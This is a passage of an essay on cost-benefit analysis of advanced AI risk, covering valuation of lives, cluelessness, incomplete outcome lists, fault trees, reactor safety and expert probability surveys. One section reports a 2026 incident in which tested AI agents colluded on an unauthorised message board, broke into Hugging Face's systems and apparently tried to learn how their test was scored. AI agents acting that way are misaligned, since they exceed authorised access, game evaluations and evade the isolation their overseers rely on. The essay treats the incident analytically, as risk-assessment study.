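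Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling brought objections of this kind to American regulation in *Priceless*. According to Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, they ridicule surveys that put the average family's willingness to pay at $70 to protect the spotted owl and $6 to protect an endangered fish. They argue that a country bans whaling because its citizens think whaling is wrong, and that a price would add no useful information. They also deny that equal numbers of deaths are equally bad. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, far fewer than the 43,500 who die in motor vehicle accidents in a year, and they think Americans were right not to respond in proportion to the numbers. Most people are especially averse to dangers that are unfamiliar, involuntary, man-made, irreversible or catastrophic, and an AI catastrophe would have all five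 features.

Sunstein replies that budgets are limited. Some studies found that some American regulations cost $100,000 or less for each life saved, while others cost tens of millions. If $10 million can save a thousand lives in one program and only one or two in another, a regulator who refuses to compare them will let people die. Ackerman and Heinzerling answer that these studies overlook illness and damage to nature, and give future lives less weight by discounting them. Sunstein thinks comparison would help regulators set priorities even if these criticisms are right.

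Sunstein is harder on the critics' alternative, the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation even where scientists are unsure that a danger is real. Regulation creates risks of its own, so in his view the principle forbids the steps it seems to require. For example, it would require a government to restrict an AI system that might help terrorists make a disease, but also forbid the restriction, because the same system might help doctors cure one. But Sunstein accepts part of the case against prices, because people act as citizens as well as consumers, and what they decide after public discussion may rightly override what they would pay in a shop.

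This reply shows that regulators have to make trade-offs, but not that they need a single unit to make them. The EU's AI Act assessment ranked equal treatment above lost profit without setting an exchange rate between them. Such a ranking is easy to follow when a right conflicts with profit, but it helps little when every option puts lives at risk, as most proposals about advanced AI do.

### Willingness to pay and wealth

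A rich person can pay more than a poor person for the same reduction in risk, even if both are equally afraid of dying. Suppose a factory could send its smoke over either of two equally populous districts, and residents would pay $500 each to avoid it in one and $50 each in the other. The cheaper choice is to pollute the poorer district. Discrimination in markets can also lower the figures for some groups, and it would be perverse to conclude that their lives matter less. Sunstein cites studies in which African-American workers received much less extra pay than white workers for taking on risk, and some in which non-union workers received little or no extra pay.

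Regulators can avoid the worst of this by using one figure for everyone, as NHTSA did for its braking rule. Economists who prefer separate figures argue that if poor people have to pay for a safety rule through higher prices, a high uniform figure can make them buy extra safety with money they would rather spend on rent. That argument depends on who pays. Sunstein would protect poor people whose willingness to pay is low if they stand to gain from the protection. Most of the world's population is in that position with advanced AI, because a few rich companies would bear most of the direct cost of a safety rule.

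A single national figure doesn't settle how to value harm abroad. If an analyst values foreign deaths at what foreigners would pay to avoid them, a death in a poor country counts for a fraction of a death in a rich one. If she uses what Americans would pay to prevent those deaths, as Cordes suggested, the result measures how generous Americans are. To treat everyone alike, she has to choose a figure on moral grounds instead of deriving it from willingness to pay.

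### People who may never be born

Nobody can ask future people what they would pay to reduce a risk, and some of them will exist only if a policy succeeds. This hardly matters in an analysis of car brakes, but it may matter more than anything else in an analysis of extinction, which would kill about eight billion people and prevent all later generations from existing.

One way to leave those generations out is to hold, as Bailey's utilitarians do, that a state of the world is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed, but it would not be worse for people who are never conceived, because they would never exist. But almost everyone thinks parents decide well if they choose not to conceive a child whose life would certainly be nothing but pain. That judgment is hard to explain by the same reasoning, because no child is better off for the parents'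 choice.

Counting possible people the same as actual people creates a different problem. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* sets out a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. An illustration with invented numbers starts with a billion very happy people, each with a welfare of 100, where anything above zero is a life worth living.

1. Raise each of them to 101 and add 200 billion people at 1. The original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the world does not seem to have become worse.
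2. Bring everyone to 2. This removes the inequality and raises total welfare from 301 billion to 402 billion, so it seems at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

These steps imply that a population of 201 billion people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a population of a billion whose lives are excellent. Yet most people believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. If every pair of populations has a definite ranking, at least one of these four judgments must be false.

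Eckersley argues that theorems like this one apply to the value of a statistical life and to the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's health service uses. He would drop the assumption that every pair of outcomes can be ranked. That leaves a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than another, worse, equal or not comparable. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must stay open, because if only one did, the others would together settle it.

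Reporting a partial order is more honest than choosing arbitrarily between the theories, but it gives an official less guidance. Eckersley suggests that an agent facing an open comparison could, among other options, ask for supervision, do more research or choose at random. For a policy to prevent extinction, an analyst could report one total for people alive today and another that includes their possible descendants. If the policy passes on the first total, and the second adds only lives worth living, she doesn't need to settle the dispute between the theories.

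### A decision aid

Many defenders of cost-benefit analysis accept much of this criticism but still want governments to use the method. Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, in *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), reject the Kaldor-Hicks test as a moral principle, since compensation that nobody pays makes nobody better off. They hold that people's overall well-being matters morally, alongside rights and fairness, and that adding up willingness to pay is a rough way to estimate it. They treat the analysis as a procedure for officials to follow, not as a definition of what makes a policy good. They also want analysts to correct for preferences that rest on false information or have nothing to do with a person's own welfare.

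A procedure can be worth using even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, provided the alternatives do worse. Without cost-benefit analysis, officials may neglect a large danger or panic about a small one, and a published calculation lets voters and courts see what the officials assumed. Sunstein writes that an agency could treat the result as binding, as a presumption that special circumstances can rebut, or as one consideration among others. He thinks even the most cautious of these approaches would change what governments do.

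This defence answers the moral objections better than the practical ones. NHTSA can compare its forecast of prevented deaths with later crash records and improve its methods. Nobody can check a forecast about human extinction this way, so there is less reason to trust that the estimate tracks well-being. Sunstein himself thinks regulators cannot do a cost-benefit analysis when they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

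### Effects nobody can foresee

Another objection applies even if one accepts every moral assumption behind the sum. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee almost none of the effects of what they do. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* lay out the argument in steps. Many acts affect which people will later exist, and so do many trivial acts that lead up to those acts. The effects of those people's lives spread without limit, so the foreseeable effects of an act are a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, nobody can know whether Hitler did wrong in starting the Holocaust. But everyone knows that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism, the view that only consequences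 make acts right or wrong, is false.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, shows how a trivial act can start such a chain. If she stops to help an old woman across the road, both of them reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and so delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so that a different child is born and has different descendants.

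Greaves argues that an act's effects don't fade with time, as some philosophers hoped, because the number of people whose identity it affects grows with each generation. She also argues that the good and bad effects don't fully cancel out, as others hoped. She models their sum as a random walk, in which each step goes one unit up or down with equal probability. After *n* steps, the average distance from the starting point is proportional to the square root of *n*. It is about 80 units after 10,000 steps and about 800 after a million. The ups and downs largely offset each other, but the remainder keeps growing and will almost certainly exceed the value of helping one person across a road. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that either of two acts will have the better actual consequences.

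She does not think this makes the sum useless, because decisions depend on expected value. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. The analyst can then decide based on the effects she can foresee, even though she knows the unforeseen ones will be larger.

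Lenman had anticipated this reply. The reply depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no evidence to favour one over another, and the principle can contradict itself. For example, the probability that the next book someone takes from a shelf is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours including red. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false but thinks that some restricted version must be true, because doctors and statisticians rely on one whenever they interpret a trial. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) makes the more modest case that nobody can defend the principle independently, but practical reasoning of any kind would collapse without it.

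Greaves thinks the reply fails in what she calls complex cases, where there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one act, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose deaths it prevents. Preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign aid may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments have no symmetry that would make them cancel out, and having arguments on both sides does not justify setting the odds at fifty-fifty.

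A licence for advanced AI models has the same structure. It might give regulators time to catch a dangerous system, or leave the lead to less careful developers. Greaves suggests that someone in this position may need to use a set of probability estimates instead of one. Suppose the licence comes out ahead on some estimates in the set and behind on others. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative beats it on *every* estimate, so it permits both licensing and not licensing. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative beats it on *any* estimate, so it permits neither. The expected consequences don't decide the matter under either rule. Greaves leaves open the possibility that a rational person should settle on their own best probabilities and act on them.

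*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her division of the cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Tyler Cowen is more optimistic in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He grants that people might be unable to know 90 or even 99.9 percent of what counts towards a good outcome. But he thinks some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when long-run estimates vary enormously, and that even a slight idea about some major consequences weakens the objection. A reply that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that larger unseen stakes do not make a saved life less valuable.

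Cowen's argument seems strong for preventing a catastrophe, which has an enormous and obvious short-run benefit. But the size of the benefit is not enough by itself, because a policy that saves tens of millions of lives will also have enormous unforeseen effects. Even a small foreseeable benefit is enough to justify the policy if those effects are symmetrical, but any reasons to expect them to be mostly good or mostly bad have to be weighed.

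The debate also assumes that each act has a definite set of consequences, even if nobody knows what they are. Greaves assumes determinism partly for this reason. Alan Hajek finds the assumption highly dubious in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. He considers whether consequentialists could appeal instead to short-term consequences or to probabilities, both of which cost-benefit analysts already use.

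### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The arguments so far concern outcomes that someone can describe. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that anyone who wants to improve the world as a whole can't rely on the calculation because of unawareness, or ignorance of what the possible outcomes are. There are some outcomes nobody has thought of. Others have names, such as "misaligned AIs take over", but each name covers a vast range of futures that differ greatly in value. An analyst has to fill in the details before she can value such an outcome, and many ways of filling them in are equally defensible. DiGiovanni thinks that if one policy is better than another under some of these ways and worse under others, she has no grounds for preferring either.

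DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary with the same title as Greaves's paper, divides the argument into three premises:

- To prefer an act on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason, and the two acts are not comparable.
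- Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any act, across all places and times, is in fact that coarse.

He rejects the reply that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering a new consequence should change people's beliefs about what else they have missed, so the unknown effects cannot stay perfectly balanced. He applies the argument to AI safety work. In his model, such work does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others, and any way of weighing the estimates is arbitrary.

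Critics have attacked more than one of these premises. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that unawareness is a serious problem but would begin with the reasons for and against a particular act. DiGiovanni counters that such reasons support an impartial preference only if there is some ground for thinking they track the total. *The Train to Arbitraryland* questions where DiGiovanni draws the line between understanding good enough for a best guess and understanding too coarse for one. He draws it by asking whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details. The test is reasonable, but two people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary, and he admits that some of this disagreement comes down to intuition.

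Perhaps the most important limit, which DiGiovanni states himself, is that the argument applies only to values that cover the whole future. It doesn't challenge honesty, compassion or other moral reasons. He trusts ordinary judgment where people understand the mechanisms that determine the result and have a record of success in similar cases. NHTSA meets both conditions when it counts crashes over the life of a car, and it doesn't need to know how those cars will affect the distant future.

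A regulator of advanced AI could narrow the question in the same way and consider only whether a rule makes a catastrophe less likely in the next twenty years. She would then leave the distant future out of the calculation and would not claim that the total identifies the best policy overall. She would still have no record of similar cases, and would still have to describe how the catastrophe might happen.

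## Listing the possible outcomes of advanced AI

To calculate an expected value, an analyst must list every possible outcome, because the probabilities must add up to one. Describing one way a catastrophe might happen provides only the first entry on that list.

### What an omission does to the total

Suppose a list is complete except for one outcome. Let E be the expected value an analyst calculates from the list, q the probability of the missing outcome and v its value. The correct expected value is

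(1 − q)E + qv

which differs from the analyst's figure by q(v − E). The error is negligible if the missing outcome is very unlikely and about as good or bad as the others. A missing catastrophe may be just as unlikely, but its v is so large that the error can exceed E itself.

Cost-benefit analysis compares the future with a rule to the future without it, so some omissions cancel out. An asteroid strike is equally likely with or without a rule on AI, so leaving it out doesn't change the rule's net benefit. An omission matters when the rule changes the outcome's probability. For example, a safety rule that costs $1 billion and has listed benefits of $400 million fails by $600 million. If the rule also lowers the chance of an unlisted $10 trillion loss from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand, that adds $1 billion in expected benefits, and the rule should pass.

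Omitting an outcome can also make a policy look better than it is. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that dams and levees made floods rarer, but also gave people a false sense of security and encouraged building on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that average yearly losses rose. An analyst who listed only the prevented floods would have wrongly concluded that the dams and levees reduced losses.

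### The fault-tree experiment

An analyst who knows that a list is incomplete can add a line for everything else. In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), the same three psychologists had already tested whether people give such a line enough weight. They used a fault tree, a diagram of a failure's possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, with specific faults under each. A seventh branch covered all other problems.

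College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and estimated how many of the delays were due to each branch of a tree of possible causes. Ninety-three of them saw the full tree, which had six named branches. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of those branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. They later gave the full tree and one of the short ones to professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

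Anyone who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The average answers reported by Slovic and colleagues fell well short of that.

| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | Correct "other" on the short tree | Actual "other" on the short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
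| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16 percent of the missing share in the first case and 28 percent in the second. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent in the first group. The researchers described the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh because the mechanics moved 41 percent, though only 16 of them saw the short tree. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower estimate of the total risk that a car would fail to start.

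Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree: they can't think of the missing causes, the branch labels are ambiguous, or they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The evidence supported the first explanation. If that explanation is right, warning readers that a list is incomplete won't correct the problem, because they still can't think of what is missing.

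### Completeness in the reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers met the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 70 person-years and cost about $4 million. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so the team had no accidents to count. It used event trees, which work forward from a first fault through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes. By combining the probabilities of small failures, the team estimated the probability of a disaster that had never happened. It concluded that, with 100 plants running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year would be one in 5 billion. The team thought its accident probabilities might be too high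 or too low by a factor of about five.

The Commission then asked outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but were certain that the study had understated its margin of error. They wrote that no one can make such trees complete "in a mathematical sense", and that an analyst can only give reasonable assurance that the missing contributions are small. They were not convinced that the study had given that assurance for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people, which it had treated as negligible.

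In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of its emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. If each system failed one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all five would fail together one time in 10 billion. Multiplying the five probabilities would have left out this common cause, even though the pumps and cables were on the engineers' list.

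The reviewers could not say whether the study's overall estimate was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on the electricity industry's own reviews, argues that the figures probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by less than a factor of four. Operating experience can set this kind of limit on the error even without a complete list of causes, because each year without a meltdown is evidence against every cause, including those nobody has thought of. It is a weaker guide to advanced AI, because developers replace their models within months, and years of safe use of an older model are little evidence of what a more capable one will do.

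Six months after the review, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem. More than three years before the accident, the 1975 study had listed small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The Commission had given them too little attention, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that its research and regulation did not reflect the study's findings.

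### Small worlds and the catch-all outcome

Decision theorists usually assume a complete list of possible outcomes. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), has an agent list every possible state of the world and the consequence of each available act in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. With two states and three acts, there are six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs.

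The table looks complete only because Savage ignored almost everything else, such as a guest who might be allergic to eggs. He called a simplified list like this a small world, and thought that people who had to consider every possibility couldn't even plan a picnic. A small world is good enough if adding more detail would not change the choice, but nobody can be sure of that without adding the detail. Savage admitted that he had no rule for choosing small worlds and had to rely on judgment and experience, which a cook has in the case of eggs.

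An analyst can make any list of outcomes complete by adding a catch-all, "something nobody has described". She might estimate its probability from how often similar lists have left something out. Its value is harder to estimate, since it could be almost anything. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 5 percent and can say only that its value lies between a loss of $1 trillion and a gain of $1 trillion. It then adds anywhere from −$50 billion to +$50 billion to the expected value, which could reverse the result of many analyses.

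The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have developed a theory of how a rational agent would deal with such gaps. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), they propose that a newly discovered outcome should take probability from the old ones in proportion, leaving the odds between them unchanged. If two outcomes have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent and a new one gets 10 percent, the old ones fall to 54 and 36. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), the agent also expects to discover outcomes she can't yet imagine, and attaches a utility to them that affects her choices. If she dreads the unknown, she will give up some expected gain to stay with a familiar option. Because this utility describes only her attitude towards the unknown, a regulator can't use it to determine how bad the unknown will turn out to be.

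The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the proportional rule can fail too. In their example, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not thought of. The party would explain what he saw, so an affair now seems less likely relative to ordinary friendship. Adding an outcome to a list of AI outcomes could likewise change the relative odds of those already listed, so an analyst may have to reconsider the whole list after each addition.

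### What lists of AI risks contain

The MIT AI Risk Repository is one of the largest catalogues of AI risks. Peter Slattery and colleagues (2024) built the first version by extracting 777 risks from the 43 published classifications they found. They sorted the risks by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system acted, whether the harm was intended, and whether it came before or after the system's release. They also sorted them by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 23 subdomains. Later editions have more than 1,600 entries.

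The repository also provides a rough measure of how much a single list omits. The original classifications covered about a third of the 23 subdomains on average, and the fullest covered only about 70 percent. These figures can't account for risks that all the experts missed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a much shorter list. Independent experts wrote the code in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for these models. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for further risks and write scenarios for each one they identify.

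The code tells companies to model these risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the code doesn't define these methods and reports no agreement on what the state of the art is. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can largely specify in advance how their systems might fail. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which can do many different things in settings its developers did not foresee and can make errors that are hard to recognise. Researchers have written increasingly sophisticated scenarios for AI catastrophes, but they have few ways to estimate how likely each one is or compare their importance.

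Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to make the search more systematic, using a method that Jackson and colleagues describe. An assessor goes through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, she considers what harm the system might do by being good or bad at something. She then traces the paths between the system and the harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. This makes it harder to overlook a whole category, although the search still depends on which headings people chose.

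Most entries on these lists are categories of outcome. "Cyberattack", for example, covers both an hour's outage at a bank and the collapse of a national power grid. An analyst can easily make a list of categories complete, for instance by dividing all harms into intended and unintended ones. But, as DiGiovanni argued, she can't value a category without filling in the details. She can value a particular outcome, with a place, a method and a number of victims, but no list of particular outcomes will ever be complete. Entries on either kind of list can also overlap. Many in the MIT repository do, so adding up their expected losses would count some of the harm twice.

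### Scenario writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using specific stories to price kinds of AI catastrophe. The method is modelled on an American terrorism insurance programme, which sent insurers a fictional scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. The scenario was specific enough for insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries, as the programme asked.

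The paper sorts events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Its procedure moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government office, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the story is in a given period and how much it would cost.
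3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that really happen.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into a single figure.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

Each story sets out who does what, including the AI system, and in what order. Ideally it also includes actions that would have prevented the disaster, so readers can see where to intervene.

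The authors then model what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. Suppose catastrophes of one kind happen at random, on average λ times a year, with an average loss of ξ. The expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who does not use the procedure might still think of the risk, with probability π. On average, her estimate is too low by

(1 − π)λξ

If the catastrophe happens once a century on average and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. With a π of one fifth, the analyst's average estimate is $100 million. She also underestimates how widely losses can vary. The procedure helps most in the early rounds, and helps less if analysts get better at imagining disasters without it.

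This result proves less than it seems to, because no one knows the true risk and the analyst's error is measured against the procedure's own estimate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters have no real outcomes against which to correct their figures for an event that has not happened. In their model, such errors make the estimate less precise but leave the average unchanged. If underwriters consistently guessed too high, however, an analyst who skipped the exercise might come closer to the true risk.

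The underwriters might well overestimate the probabilities. People judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing a rare hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They cite biologists who raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA in the 1970s and soon regretted it, as the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Keeping the writers and underwriters independent should help, because nobody then estimates the probability of a scenario they wrote, but reading a scenario could still make it seem more likely to the underwriters.

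The details also make the story hard to price. A bomb will almost certainly never go off at that corner at that minute, so the probability of the exact story is close to zero. To price the whole category, an underwriter has to decide which details matter and how many similar attacks the story represents. Two underwriters who agree about the story could still disagree widely on both questions. No one knows how many unimagined catastrophes remain after each round, either. The paper warns that people who speculate in this way may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined, much as the students underestimated "all other problems".

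### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides a small test of the lists. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

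The EU code had named the general categories a year earlier. Its four risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, and it lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also quote a 2023 warning from Toby Shevlane and colleagues that developers cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in an environment with many agents.

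The code's descriptions of its four risks, however, do not mention agents that attack an outside company to learn how their own test is scored. Carpenter and colleagues give four examples of AI catastrophe, involving transport, energy, pathogens and weapons, and the break-in fits none of them. Someone may have imagined it beforehand, but a company would not have found it by working through either list.

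This would have mattered to an underwriter, even though the break-in was far from a catastrophe. The code describes the cyber risk as a model *enabling* attacks, which suggests a criminal or a hostile government asking for help, so an underwriter would probably start by estimating how many such attackers there are. But the frequency of incidents like the one at Hugging Face depends on how many tests AI companies run and how well they isolate their agents. Anyone who assumed the agents would act independently would also have made the Browns Ferry mistake, because one message board connected hundreds of them.

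## Giving AI outcomes probabilities

After listing an outcome, an analyst still needs its probability to add it to the total. Estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity range from almost zero to almost one, and economists have argued for a century about whether such probabilities mean anything.

### Knight and Keynes

Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921 because people were using the word "risk" for both. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He thought the weather was only moderately uncertain, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years, because he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for either.

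People have to act despite uncertainty, and Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Keynes's remark that they behave as if they had "a good Benthamite calculation" behind them, with each advantage and disadvantage multiplied by its probability. According to Keynes, they do this by assuming that the future will resemble the present, trusting that prices already reflect what is coming, and copying what other people believe. He expected these habits to fail when something really new happened. Sunstein gives the example of someone who concludes that AI will do no terrible harm because earlier inventions did none.

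The political theorist Jon Elster gave the extreme example of a political scientist pressed into stating the probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000. He doubted that anyone would even consider acting on the answer. Probabilities for AI outcomes are easier to estimate, because most forecasts cover years or decades, and test results and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in provide some evidence. But the analyst needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a thousand, and that evidence may not be enough to determine which.

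### What a choice reveals

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, whatever people say about their probabilities. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) applies this argument to government agencies. Commuters may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, and they would stay home if they thought an attack was at all likely.

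The Dutch book argument is meant to show that ignoring the rules of probability is irrational. Suppose an official believes that a new AI treaty will either hold or collapse. She will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it holds, and $60 for another that pays $100 if it collapses. Anyone who sells her both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100, whatever happens to the treaty. She can avoid this guaranteed loss only if the most she will pay for the two tickets adds up to no more than $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one.

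The full argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of a bet, but most people would refuse to bet on the end of the world. Phillips-Robins answers that an official can't refuse. She has to choose some policy, even if it is to do nothing, and society is harmed if she chooses badly. He concludes that agencies are already using probabilities and should state them and try to improve them.

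He is right that an agency has to choose, but its choice reveals very little about the probability. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would eliminate the chance of a $10 trillion loss. An agency that adopts the rule because of its expected value must think the chance is greater than 1 in 10,000. It might think the chance is 1 in 5,000, which makes the expected loss $2 billion, or 1 in 5, which makes it $2 trillion. The threshold also depends on how the agency values the loss. If it valued the same disaster at $1 trillion, adopting the rule would imply that it thinks the chance is greater than 1 in 1,000. And an agency may reject the rule because it lacks the legal authority to adopt it.

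The Dutch book argument doesn't supply the missing number either, because it tests only whether a person's probabilities are consistent. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and its absence 99.9 percent passes, as does someone who says 10 and 90. The official can also avoid a certain loss without settling on a single probability. For example, she could buy the ticket on the treaty holding for at most $20 and sell it for at least $60, and buy the other ticket for at most $40 and sell it for at least $80. These prices correspond to a range of 20 to 60 percent for the chance that the treaty holds.

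Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule object that a probability someone was forced to give lacks "any credible epistemic warrant". Phillips-Robins replies that officials should make better estimates, since the intuitions they would otherwise rely on suffer from the same biases. He also thinks they should make a case in words whenever a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. To make better estimates, officials need some way to find out how good their present ones are.

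### Surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a date. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

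Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the latest answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Wording also mattered a great deal elsewhere in the survey. Respondents saw a 50 percent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they saw the same chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2098.

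The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a standing panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates and introduces a dashboard where AI models forecast the same kinds of disaster every week. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) gives the models' early forecasts.

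For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT instead had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk anonymously in late 2025, read one another's reasons, and revise their answers over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. One bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so this threshold for catastrophe is far lower than the others.

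| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| FRI: expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| FRI: expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| FRI: AI models | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| FRI: AI models | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
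| MIT: 272 experts | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

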